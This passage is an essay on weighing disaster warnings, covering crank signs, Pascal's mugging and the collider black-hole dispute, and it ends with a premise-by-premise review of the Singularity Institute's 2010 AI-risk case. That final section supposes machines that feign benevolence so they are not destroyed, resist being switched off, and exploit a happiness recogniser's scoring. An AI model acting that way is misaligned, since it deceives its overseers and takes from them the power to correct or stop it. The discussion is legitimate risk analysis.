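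The opposite mistake is to trust unsound work because it looks respectable. One of Gardner's examples was George McCready Price, a creationist who published the college textbook *The New Geology* in 1923. Price argued that geologists reason in a circle, because they date rocks by the fossils in them and then cite the order of the fossils as proof of evolution. He also disputed their standard explanation for fossils that appear in the wrong order. In his 1950 article on "hermit scientists", Gardner wrote that even a sceptical reader would find the book hard to refute without a considerable background in geology.

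To a layperson, Price would seem to have met Carroll's demand to confront objections. His manner was a clearer warning sign. He wrote of having to reform geology "almost single-handed" and complained that editors had banged their doors in his face. These remarks were useful evidence for readers who couldn't check the geology.

Manner is also the easiest thing to change, and people can learn what to change from a published checklist. Aaronson's figure for the share of wrong breakthroughs written without TeX is 60%. If 5% of right ones also lack it, using TeX has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 in the author's favour (95% divided by 40%). But TeX is free, and if most cranks learn it, so that only 10% of wrong papers still lack it, the ratio falls to 1.06 and using TeX is almost worthless as evidence. Confronting a known impossibility result is much harder to fake, because an author has to understand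 the result first.

People interested in speculative technology knew about these lists by February 1998, when someone posted Baez's index to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological progress. The message, *Crackpot Index* (1998), suggested that members could take several of the index's provisions to heart. Anyone who followed this advice would have lowered their score, whether or not their ideas improved.

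The sociologists Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo argued in *Demarcating fringe science for policy* (2017) that it is hard to separate fringe physics from the mainstream by logic alone. In *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (2016), they described the many organisations and publishing outlets that have grown up outside mainstream physics. This makes Gardner's first sign, isolation, harder to apply, because a fringe physicist today can have colleagues, conferences and journals, all of them fringe. To judge whether an author is isolated, a reader should therefore ask whether any of the author's colleagues would say the theory is wrong.

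### When a claim sounds absurd

Many people stop reading a strange warning before they have noticed anything about its author, because the claim itself sounds absurd. Yudkowsky called this reaction the absurdity heuristic in a 2007 post, "Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias". He accepted that it often works, but thought it a very poor guide to the future, because much of what happened in the twentieth century would have sounded absurd in the nineteenth. He added that none of it violated the conservation of energy, which scientists already knew about in 1850.

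A claim can sound absurd without contradicting established science. A perpetual-motion machine conflicts with a law that scientists have tested for well over a century and, as Carroll explained, with the atomic physics and electromagnetic theory from which that law can be derived. Stones falling from the sky conflicted with no such law or theory. According to Gardner, eighteenth-century astronomers refused to believe in them largely because the idea reminded them of medieval superstition, and they gave in only after several thousand small meteorites fell on the French town of L'Aigle in 1803. A reader who finds a warning absurd can ask which known fact it contradicts. If it only resembles science fiction, the objection is much weaker.

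Yudkowsky's history is one-sided because it leaves out the absurd-sounding forecasts that failed. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* wrote that, to cure people of the absurdity heuristic, it would be better to show them absurd-sounding ideas backed by plenty of data than to offer predictions about the Singularity.

It is also easy to count absurdity twice. Someone who gives a warning a prior of 1% probably chose such a low number because the warning sounds strange. If they then lower the number further because of that strangeness, they are using the same evidence again.

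### One group and two cult checklists

Commenters on the same post also disagreed about whether groups met checklists for cults. One suggested that some of the movements close to LessWrong probably counted as cults. Another replied that Wikipedia listed seven sets of criteria for cults, all from anti-cult activists with every incentive to define cults broadly, and that these movements fitted none of them. A critic then applied two of the seven lists, by Eileen Barker and Shirley Harrison, to LessWrong item by item and concluded that it was a likely cult on both. A defender went through the same two lists and concluded that it probably wasn't.

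The critic and the defender agreed on one of Barker's items, an unequivocal focus on a certain goal. They disagreed about the facts on others. The critic thought other people made important decisions for members, citing the many who had signed up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) on the advice of Yudkowsky and Hanson. The defender believed most people who posted on the site had not signed up, and that readers voted up comments from the doubters. Neither had figures, but a survey of members could have settled the disagreement.

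Elsewhere, the critic and the defender disagreed mainly about how to read the criteria. One item concerns sharp distinctions between "us" and "them" that are not open for discussion. The critic thought the site's hostility to religion met this criterion. The defender answered that members had discussed religion before rejecting it, still greatly valued the work of the religious mathematician Robert Aumann, and did not regard believers as "satanic", Barker's word.

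The critic counted at least four of Barker's six items as applying, and the defender counted two to four. They could have agreed on four and still reached opposite verdicts, because neither said how many items a group must meet to count as a cult.

They also disagreed about money. The critic pointed out that some of the Institute's funds went to paying Yudkowsky. The defender promised to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's salary proved far above the average for researchers at comparable non-profits. Someone looked up the Institute's tax form and reported that Yudkowsky had received $88,610 in 2008, while the median income where he lived was $69,000. This comparison didn't decide the bet, which was about researchers' pay.

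Yudkowsky had argued in "Cultish Countercultishness" (2007) that it did little good to ask nervously whether a group was a cult, partly because a real cult would deny it. He advised people to look at details instead, such as whether the group reasons well and whether it harms its members. The argument over LessWrong supports him to some extent, since the critic and the defender made most progress when they stopped arguing about the label and discussed cryonics or pay. But he led the group being criticized and had an interest in turning attention away from the label. His advice also requires newcomers to judge the group's reasoning, which they may be unable to do.

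A reliable verdict on LessWrong would have helped a reader decide whether its members were like the followers of Goldman's guru, but it would have been much weaker evidence about AI risk.

The journalist John Horgan and Yudkowsky later argued over this kind of inference in an interview for Scientific American. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked why he was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people, which "never works". He said the question turned on how an AI's improvements to itself would add up. Suppose each improvement makes the AI clever enough to find another one *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements keep growing and the AI could become far more intelligent than people. If *k* is below 1, the improvements shrink, and at one half, for example, all the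 later ones together would amount to no more than the first. Some people will find the Singularity a comforting escape whatever the value of *k*, so their escapism is very little evidence about *k*.

"Never works" is too strong. If escapism explains why so many clever people believe in the Singularity, their belief is poor evidence for it. But Horgan's charge of escapism doesn't rebut the argument about *k*.

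Yudkowsky compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet. He said the right method is to open the closet and look, though people often think it rational to disbelieve in the goblins because only foolish people believe in them. Nobody could yet look at a machine improving itself to far beyond the human level, so he suggested peeking through the crack of the door by asking what else would be true of the world if such improvements always fizzled out. For example, he argued that if progress stalled at the human level, chess programs should have become much harder to improve once they had overtaken people, and they had not. A critic could answer the argument itself by replying that chess is a narrow game with fixed rules and may be a poor guide to research.

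## How the stakes of a disaster warning change the decision

Someone who hears a warning of disaster has to decide whether to believe it, whether to read further, and whether to act on it. A low probability can settle the first decision and leave the other two open. For example, a doctor who puts the chance that a lump is cancerous at 2% doesn't believe the patient has cancer. She will still order a scan, because missing a cancer would be much worse than doing an unnecessary scan, but she won't operate before seeing the result.

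### The chance that an argument is wrong

When the stakes are very high, even tiny probabilities matter, and so do mistakes in estimating them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They pointed out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

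P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion and the second about one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's own figure.

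Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cited research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Scientists also make serious mistakes when they know that lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left some lithium-7 reactions out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

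An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure of one in a billion, but only by one in a billion at most. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same chance of error would hardly have changed the estimate.

### The fear that a collider would destroy the Earth

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety case with three layers. Any such black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, and charged black holes from natural cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were stable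 and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have long since destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues took the destruction of the Earth to be at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They supposed that the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought optimistic. Even then, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a number that low.

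This last number is the weak point of the calculation. If an argument for safety fails, a reader should return to roughly their prior. Someone who had thought the chance of disaster was one in a million would then expect less than one death on average, while someone who started at 1% would expect 6,500. The formula therefore doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous to run, because the decision depended on a number that nobody had estimated. Ord and colleagues asked for more work on it.

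Having three arguments, like having several experts who agree, helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a shared mistake also has a one in a thousand chance of ruining all three, the chance that they all fail is about one in a thousand.

The safety case for an earlier American collider had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this five years after the collider started running. When they corrected for it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion despite the flaw in the argument.

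According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano cited probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The physics may imply probabilities that low if it is right, but no reader could be that sure it is right. The Earth has survived the collider so far, but this is little evidence of who was right, since survival would also have been almost certain if the risk were one in a million.

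### An argument that is probably wrong can still raise the risk

The same formula applies to warnings. Suppose someone argues that the chance of a disaster is 50%. A reader thinks the argument has a 2% chance of being sound, and that otherwise the risk is 0.1%:

50% × 2% + 0.1% × 98% ≈ 1.1%

The reader is 98% sure the argument is wrong and almost 99% sure the disaster won't happen. Their estimate of the risk is still 11 times what it would be if they were certain the argument was wrong.

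Nearly all of that increase comes from the 2%, which the reader may have chosen only because it sounds suitably low. If the argument's chance of being sound is really 0.02%, the risk is 0.11%, and the warning has made almost no difference. One way to check the 2% is to apply it to 100 unrelated warnings of this kind, which should produce about one disaster from the arguments that are sound, and ask whether past warnings have come true that often. The check doesn't work for disasters that would leave nobody to record them.

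### Judging the people who say it is safe

Opponents of the collider went to court, but judges decided the cases without settling the physics. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of one suit because the plaintiff had shown only a speculative fear and the US government didn't control CERN.

Johnson (2009), a law professor, asked in *The Black Hole Case* what a judge could do if such a case went ahead. Johnson thought that a judge could not check Giddings and Mangano's work and would get little help from rival experts, because most of them would fear for either their livelihoods or their lives.

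Weighing costs against benefits was no easier. The American judge Richard Posner had valued human extinction at $600 trillion and calculated that the earlier collider would produce a net loss of $100 million. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others he considered just as reasonable and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

He proposed that courts instead examine how likely the scientists were to be mistaken. A judge could ask whether the theory behind the safety case was new and still changing, how many chances for error the work contained, whether the scientists' community discouraged doubts, and what the scientists stood to gain.

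CERN did badly on these questions. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators would be too weak to make black holes, but by 2001 theorists had calculated that the new collider might make them if space had extra dimensions. The next safety argument was that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading theorist questioned this in 2004. The 2008 argument depended, in some scenarios, on observations of eight stars, and the data on five of them came from one paper. Everyone who wrote the two main safety documents of 2008 was connected with CERN. Johnson thought it would be a scandal if a drug company tried to sell a medicine on the basis of a safety assessment like that.

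Defenders of the collider replied that physicists love their children too. Johnson answered that nobody accused them of wanting to destroy the Earth, but that they might accept a higher risk than other people would. Four physicists had calculated that, on one set of assumptions, the risk from the earlier collider was below one in 5,000, and described this as a comfortable margin. They revised the figure to one in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised their analysis.

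All this is a good reason to give CERN's assurances less weight, but most of it is not evidence of danger. CERN would probably have asked its own people for a safety report whether or not the machine was dangerous. The changing arguments are more worrying, though scientists who add a new argument when an old one comes into doubt are doing what their critics want. Johnson overstated the change when he said the evaporation argument had been abandoned. CERN's safety group (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues) still expected any black holes to evaporate, and separately considered what would happen if they didn't. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were very slight, but he wanted a judge to decide because a judge could order people to testify and hand over documents.

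Source evaluation therefore applies as much to people who offer reassurance as to those who give warnings. Someone in 2010 who discounted the Singularity Institute's warning because the Institute used it to raise money should also have discounted reassurance from AI researchers whose funding depended on their work seeming safe. As one remedy, Ord and colleagues recommended having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can, having a second try to show that the danger is real, and letting each criticise the other.

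### How much reading is worth the time

Reading more about a warning has practical value only if it might change what the reader does. Suppose a full examination takes 20 hours and has a 2% chance of changing a decision. A reader who did this 50 times would spend 1,000 hours and change one decision on average, so the reading is worth the time if that change is worth at least 1,000 hours. A student choosing a field of research might easily gain that much, since 1,000 hours is about six months of full-time work.

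The 2% here is the chance that reading the argument will change the reader's plans, not the probability of the disaster. For a reader who now puts the risk at 1.1% and would change their plans only above 5%, it is the chance that reading will raise their estimate above 5%.

Some changes will also be mistakes. If one change in four is a mistake that loses 1,000 hours, each good change must be worth nearly 1,700 hours for the reading to break even. Readers who find bad arguments as convincing as good ones, a position Scott Alexander described, would do better to ask someone more capable of judging them.

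A reader can split the 20 hours into stages, starting with a short one and continuing only if the result justifies it. If changing the decision is worth 1,000 hours, a two-hour stage is worth starting when it has at least roughly a 2 in 1,000 chance of changing it. The table applies this rule to three stages.

| Stage | Time | Chance of a changed decision needed | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
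| Quick check of the source | 15 minutes | 1 in 4,000 | Nobody explains how the disaster would happen, or a specialist has answered the argument in detail and the author has no reply |
| Sample of the argument | 2 hours | 1 in 500 | A step that the conclusion needs turns out to be wrong, or the reader can't judge the steps |
| Full examination | 20 hours | 1 in 50 | More reading is unlikely to change the decision |

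In the first stage, signs that the author is a crank can lower a warning's priority, but a missing degree is not enough reason to stop reading. In the second, readers should choose for themselves which steps of the argument to check, starting with the one that looks weakest, because an author will tend to show the strongest. Readers who can't judge the steps should stay close to their prior and, if they can, ask a specialist about the weakest one. A full examination has to cover the best opponent's case as well as the author's.

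Suppose a reader faces 100 warnings. Examining all of them fully would take 2,000 hours, which few people have to spare. If 20 pass the quick check and three of those survive the sample, the three stages take 125 hours in total. But if each of the first two stages lets through 80% of the sound warnings that reach it, 36% of the sound warnings never get a full examination, which is a serious loss.

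Germany's constitutional court, the BVerfG (2010), reasoned in a similar order when a woman asked it to make the government act against the collider. The court held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state has to act, and that a disaster of apocalyptic size must be practically ruled out. But it also required anyone demanding protection to first give a coherent account of the danger. Without that requirement, the judges said, officials could not tell relevant warnings from prophecies. The woman lost because she could not "give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as quoted in SBS's *Woman fails to halt atom smasher*.

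### Pascal's mugging

If high stakes can justify attention to an unlikely claim, a crank can seemingly command anyone's attention by claiming that more is at stake. Yudkowsky raised an extreme form of this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

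The threat's low probability may not be enough reason to dismiss it. On some standard ways of assigning priors, a claim's probability depends on the length of its description, and a few more symbols can make the number of victims vastly larger while making the claim only slightly less probable. By the rule of multiplying the probability by the number of victims, the person threatened should pay. Yudkowsky would not have paid and said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality, but he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI that followed this rule would have no instinct to reject the answer.

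*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses a promise instead of a threat. The philosopher Blaise Pascal is carrying 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. A mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the money, and Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

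One reply to Pascal's mugging is that bigger promises are less believable. If a promise ten times as large is also at least ten times less likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Bostrom's Pascal makes a similar point early in the dialogue, when he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres, and Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects. Robin Hanson proposed what became known as a leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it would put in the hearer's power. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise such claims even when they are probable enough to deserve attention. A penalty strong enough to rule out every mugger's claim might also keep people from believing a true warning.

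Another reply is that the possibilities cancel out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths any more likely than paying would. Ord and colleagues used this reply when critics said that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil. They wrote that, with no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The reply separates warnings that describe a mechanism from those that don't, which the German court also wanted. It works less well against the mugger, because people carry out their threats slightly more often than chance, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake even a tiny difference would outweigh everything else.

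People could also ignore probabilities below some limit. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this approach but admits that the choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary. Or they could refuse to give in to threats, since paying one mugger encourages others. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* pointed out in October 2010 that this policy doesn't help with Bostrom's version, where the mugger offers a reward. It doesn't help with sincere warnings either, because the person giving the warning is not threatening to cause the disaster. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected value calculations, and the two discuss how far this would protect him.

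Many warnings are not Pascal's muggings, because the probabilities are not tiny. The relevant probability is the one that remains after the reader has allowed for the claim being wrong. In the earlier example it was 1.1%, which is small but far higher than in a Pascal's mugging, and people buy insurance against less likely events. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sets the objection aside for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but that reason is not enough, since a mugger can also claim to be certain.

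A reader's own effect on the disaster may still be tiny. Someone who accepts a 1.1% risk but has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the outcome must again multiply a very small number by a very large one. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents this problem through a dialogue in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. The problem therefore matters more for whether an individual should act, such as by donating, than for whether a government or a research field should investigate a danger.

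Readers can mostly prevent the claimed stakes from dictating how long they spend on a warning by limiting their total reading time in advance. Someone might set aside 50 hours a year for warnings of disaster and give the time to whichever ones do best at each stage. Almost anyone can claim that human extinction is at stake, so the claim doesn't help a reader choose between the people who make it. A crank would get no extra time by raising the number of victims from billions to 3^^^^3.

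## The Singularity Institute's arguments tested premise by premise

In 2010, anyone who wanted to examine the Institute's warning in full first had to work out what the argument was. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still had not found a clear logical argument for the danger. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, which had also helped to fund his OpenCog project. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with his praise for it as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Yet he had to reconstruct the Institute's argument before he could answer it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an October 2010 essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

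A reader attempting the same thing could draw on *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2010 summary, Yudkowsky's blog posts and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). There was also a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in draft and published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Together these texts yield seven premises:

1. Machines can become more intelligent than people.
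2. Greater intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and resist interference.
4. Machine intelligence could improve too fast for people to correct their mistakes.
5. Goals that are safe for humans are hard to specify.
6. Work on safe goals must begin before such machines exist.
7. The Institute can do that work.

Premises 1 to 5 make the case for the danger, and premises 6 and 7 the case for the Institute's remedy.

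The Singularity Institute's conclusion had a strong and a weak version. Goertzel attacked the strong one, which he called the Scary Idea. It held that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a proof of its safety is highly likely to end the human race. Yudkowsky and colleagues made a weaker claim in 2010, that many designs might look safe at first but could cause extinction. Goertzel accepted that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but objected that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. The weaker claim was enough for deciding whether the danger deserved any attention, but the people who told Goertzel they hoped his project would fail, because otherwise he would kill everybody, needed the stronger one.

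### Premise 1: machines can exceed human intelligence

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that evolution did not optimise humans for intelligence, and that we are the first species intelligent enough to produce a technological civilisation and possibly the least intelligent that could. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had also argued that people can give a machine more hardware and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. A lay reader could check most of this. Transistor speeds are easy to look up, and a reader can see without understanding AI that the first species to cross a threshold is unlikely to be the most intelligent one possible.

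Scott Aaronson discussed the premise in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a reply to Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their brains to computers by about 2045. A commenter doubted that anyone could talk about greater-than-human intelligence without a clear idea of what intelligence is. Aaronson answered that people would recognise it by its results, for example if it took a second or less to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

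He himself doubted that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, because any computer beyond a certain threshold can simulate any other, though perhaps more slowly. He thought we could still follow what they did by replaying it in extreme slow motion. That limits how strange a machine could be, but offers little reassurance about safety. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes, and people who needed a year to follow it could hardly intervene in time.

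Aaronson agreed that the Singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics. Premise 1 was probably the best supported of the seven, as long as it set no date.

### Premise 2: intelligence does not bring good goals

Much of *Creating Friendly AI* is about human traits that people wrongly expect a machine to share. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness, for example, is a product of evolution, so a machine need not be selfish. By the same reasoning, it need not be kind. In his later chapter he pointed to natural selection, which produces intricate designs without being friendly or hostile to anyone.

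A lay reader could confirm from such examples that a process can become very good at something without having good aims. The examples don't show how often this would happen.

One objection from moral philosophy is that a more rational machine would also have better values. This would follow if Immanuel Kant was right, a possibility that the philosopher David Chalmers raised in a 2010 paper, according to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*. But if David Hume was right, reason serves whatever goals an agent happens to have. Goertzel suggested more loosely that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. A layperson cannot settle the dispute between Hume and Kant, but Hume may well have been right, and that is enough to support a warning.

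Goertzel and others stated the premise as the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly. A more practical objection is that nobody builds a mind by picking one at random. Nearly all aeroplanes fly, even though almost no arrangement of their parts would, because engineers choose the arrangement and test it. To show that the minds people build would probably be unfriendly, the Institute also had to show that engineers who tried to build a safe machine would probably fail, which is premise 5.

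Philosophers stated premise 2 more carefully after 2010. Nick Bostrom formalised the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an artificial agent's final goals are independent of its level of intelligence. Armstrong later defended a narrow version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

### Premise 3: most goals give reasons to gain resources and resist interference

The Institute's summary used this premise to explain how a machine without malice could still be dangerous. It would even have a reason to seem benevolent at first, since it could not achieve its goals if people destroyed it. To explain why a machine would protect its goals, the summary gave the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to.

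Readers could test this premise by thinking through a few goals. Whether a machine's goal is to prove theorems, cure a disease or win at chess, more computers would usually help, and being switched off would not.

All these cases assume a machine that plans ahead and pursues its goal without limit. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a scenario in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware. A machine that worked on the problem for a week and then stopped would have no reason to do that. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that many AIs would converge towards maximising some goal, but referred readers to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for the argument. They did give one reason, that AIs which developed under evolutionary pressure would come to value reproduction above supporting humans.

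People are the only known example of general intelligence, and they don't obviously maximise anything. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky under Aaronson's post conceded that human minds presumably don't divide neatly into goals and an engine for achieving them. Premise 3 is convincing for machines that do divide that way, but in 2010 nobody knew whether the first very capable machines would.

### Premise 4: improvement could be fast

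If machines improved slowly, people might notice a bad goal and correct it. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on the speed of improvement. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, but later improvements are harder because the easiest come first.

They admitted that the rate was hard to estimate and gave reasons to expect a high one. The most concrete was about hardware. If software is what holds AI back, computers will keep getting cheaper while programmers look for the right program. Suppose that a human-level AI needs one large computer, and that 10,000 such computers exist by the time someone writes it. One artificial researcher could soon become 10,000, before any of them had improved its own design. (The numbers are invented.)

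A lay reader could follow this reasoning but had no way to check whether software was the bottleneck or how quickly the improvements would get harder. For the full case on speed, supporters sent readers to Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog debate, later republished as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Goertzel thought a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to far beyond human ability, was possible but very unlikely until a machine had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. In a 2003 message to the SL4 list, he had already identified the split between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a soft one as the key point in the whole discussion (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*).

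If Goertzel was right, people would have some warning and some early machines to study. But his objection mostly concerns how AI would reach human level, and the hardware argument concerns what happens once it does, so both could be correct.

### Premise 5: safe goals are hard to specify

The best support for this premise came from examples. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone using a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. They wish for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre, and the building explodes and hurls her body into the air. The wish didn't specify that she should be alive, and it left out a great many other conditions that nobody would think to list. Anyone can repeat the exercise by writing down a goal in one sentence and looking for a disastrous way to achieve it.

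This shows that short instructions fail, but engineers could have a machine learn its goals from examples. In his chapter, Yudkowsky answered this suggestion with the story of a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, but such failures are a real problem for people who build neural networks.

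Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed machines that would value human happiness and recognise it from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard answered that the Institute was imagining a superintelligence worse than ordinary people at telling a human from a doll. In 2006 he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also make it recognise expressions more accurately than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it.

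Hibbard was surely right that a very intelligent machine could tell a person from a picture. Whether it would act on that distinction depends on its goal. If the goal is to get the highest score from a recogniser that its designers built, the machine will look for whatever scores highest, even if it can tell that the designers meant something else. A better recogniser would make fewer errors for the machine to exploit. The two men disagreed about whether it could make few enough, and neither had a working system or a calculation to settle the question.

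Goertzel doubted that human values were especially fragile, because they have changed over time and already take many forms. But an AI's values could fall outside that range if its designers missed something that all human cultures share. He also thought machines would learn human values best by interacting with people. The Institute partly agreed, since its 2010 summary suggests designing an AI to learn them by observing people and asking them questions. They still disagreed about how reliable this learning had to be before the machine became powerful, and the answer depends heavily on premise 4.

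### Premise 6: the work must begin early

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that, with so much at stake, it was best to allow for the possibility of human-level AI within decades, though they did not claim that it was near.

Aaronson, who had worked as an AI programmer at Cornell, guessed that it would take "many more centuries or millennia", barring surprises. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of "AI's key" with knowledge that AI was far away. When powered flight and atomic energy were only five years off, he wrote, they still looked fifty years off or impossible. Aaronson disputed the history. He thought physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was feasible but would require turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. He also doubted that AI had a key, comparing it to cancer or climate change, a problem with "a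 million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys. If he was right, a sudden leap would also be less likely, which counts against premise 4.

Examples of surprise can support either side. Leading AI experts of the 1960s thought computer vision was about as hard as a student's summer project, according to a textbook foreword that another commenter quoted. It was still unsolved forty years later. A reader who took both kinds of example seriously would have considered a very wide range of dates possible, with some chance of AI within decades and a considerable chance of a much longer wait.

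Even if AI might come soon, early work is worthwhile only if it helps. Aaronson asked how anyone could know centuries in advance what preparations to make, or whether they would do more harm than good. A commenter answered that nobody could be sure it was still early, and that a mistake in the first powerful AI might leave no second chance. This is a good reason to want preparations, but it doesn't show that any particular one would work.

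Goertzel proposed instead to build simple machines first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. People could then use that research to decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. His plan is sensible if progress is gradual, but the experiments would themselves be dangerous if an early machine could suddenly improve itself far beyond its makers, so the case for his plan also depends on premise 4.

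In practice, Aaronson's disagreement with the Institute was fairly small. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, just as others worry about asteroids, and in 2008 only a few people were devoting theirs to it.

### Premise 7: the Institute can do the work

As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises the idea, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals, and look for the wishes on which their answers converge. He also planned a mathematical proof that an AI's main goal would stay the same as it rewrote itself. According to the 2010 summary, a proof seemed necessary because an AI might change its own code a million times in a row. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the goals would have a 37% chance of surviving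 all the changes.

In 2005, Hibbard found several problems with this plan. The Institute had published no details of the proof. People's wishes might not converge, because any prediction of what they would want covers many possible futures. The Institute was also unlikely to build true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense, and if it did, he expected the government to take over the project. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a computer scientist whose work the US government tried to suppress after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

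His argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem was weaker. The theorem shows that a consistent mathematical system of sufficient power contains true statements that it cannot prove. But the Institute needed a proof about only one program, which it could try to design so that a proof was possible.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and nobody could define "friendly" precisely enough to use it in a proof. He also suspected that any intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. The Institute could answer some of this, because Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to guarantee only what an AI would try to do. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue cannot show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but it might show that Deep Blue is searching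 for winning positions rather than losing ones. The Institute still had to define the goal. Goertzel thought that his own design, GOLEM, was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but GOLEM needed far too much computing power to build.

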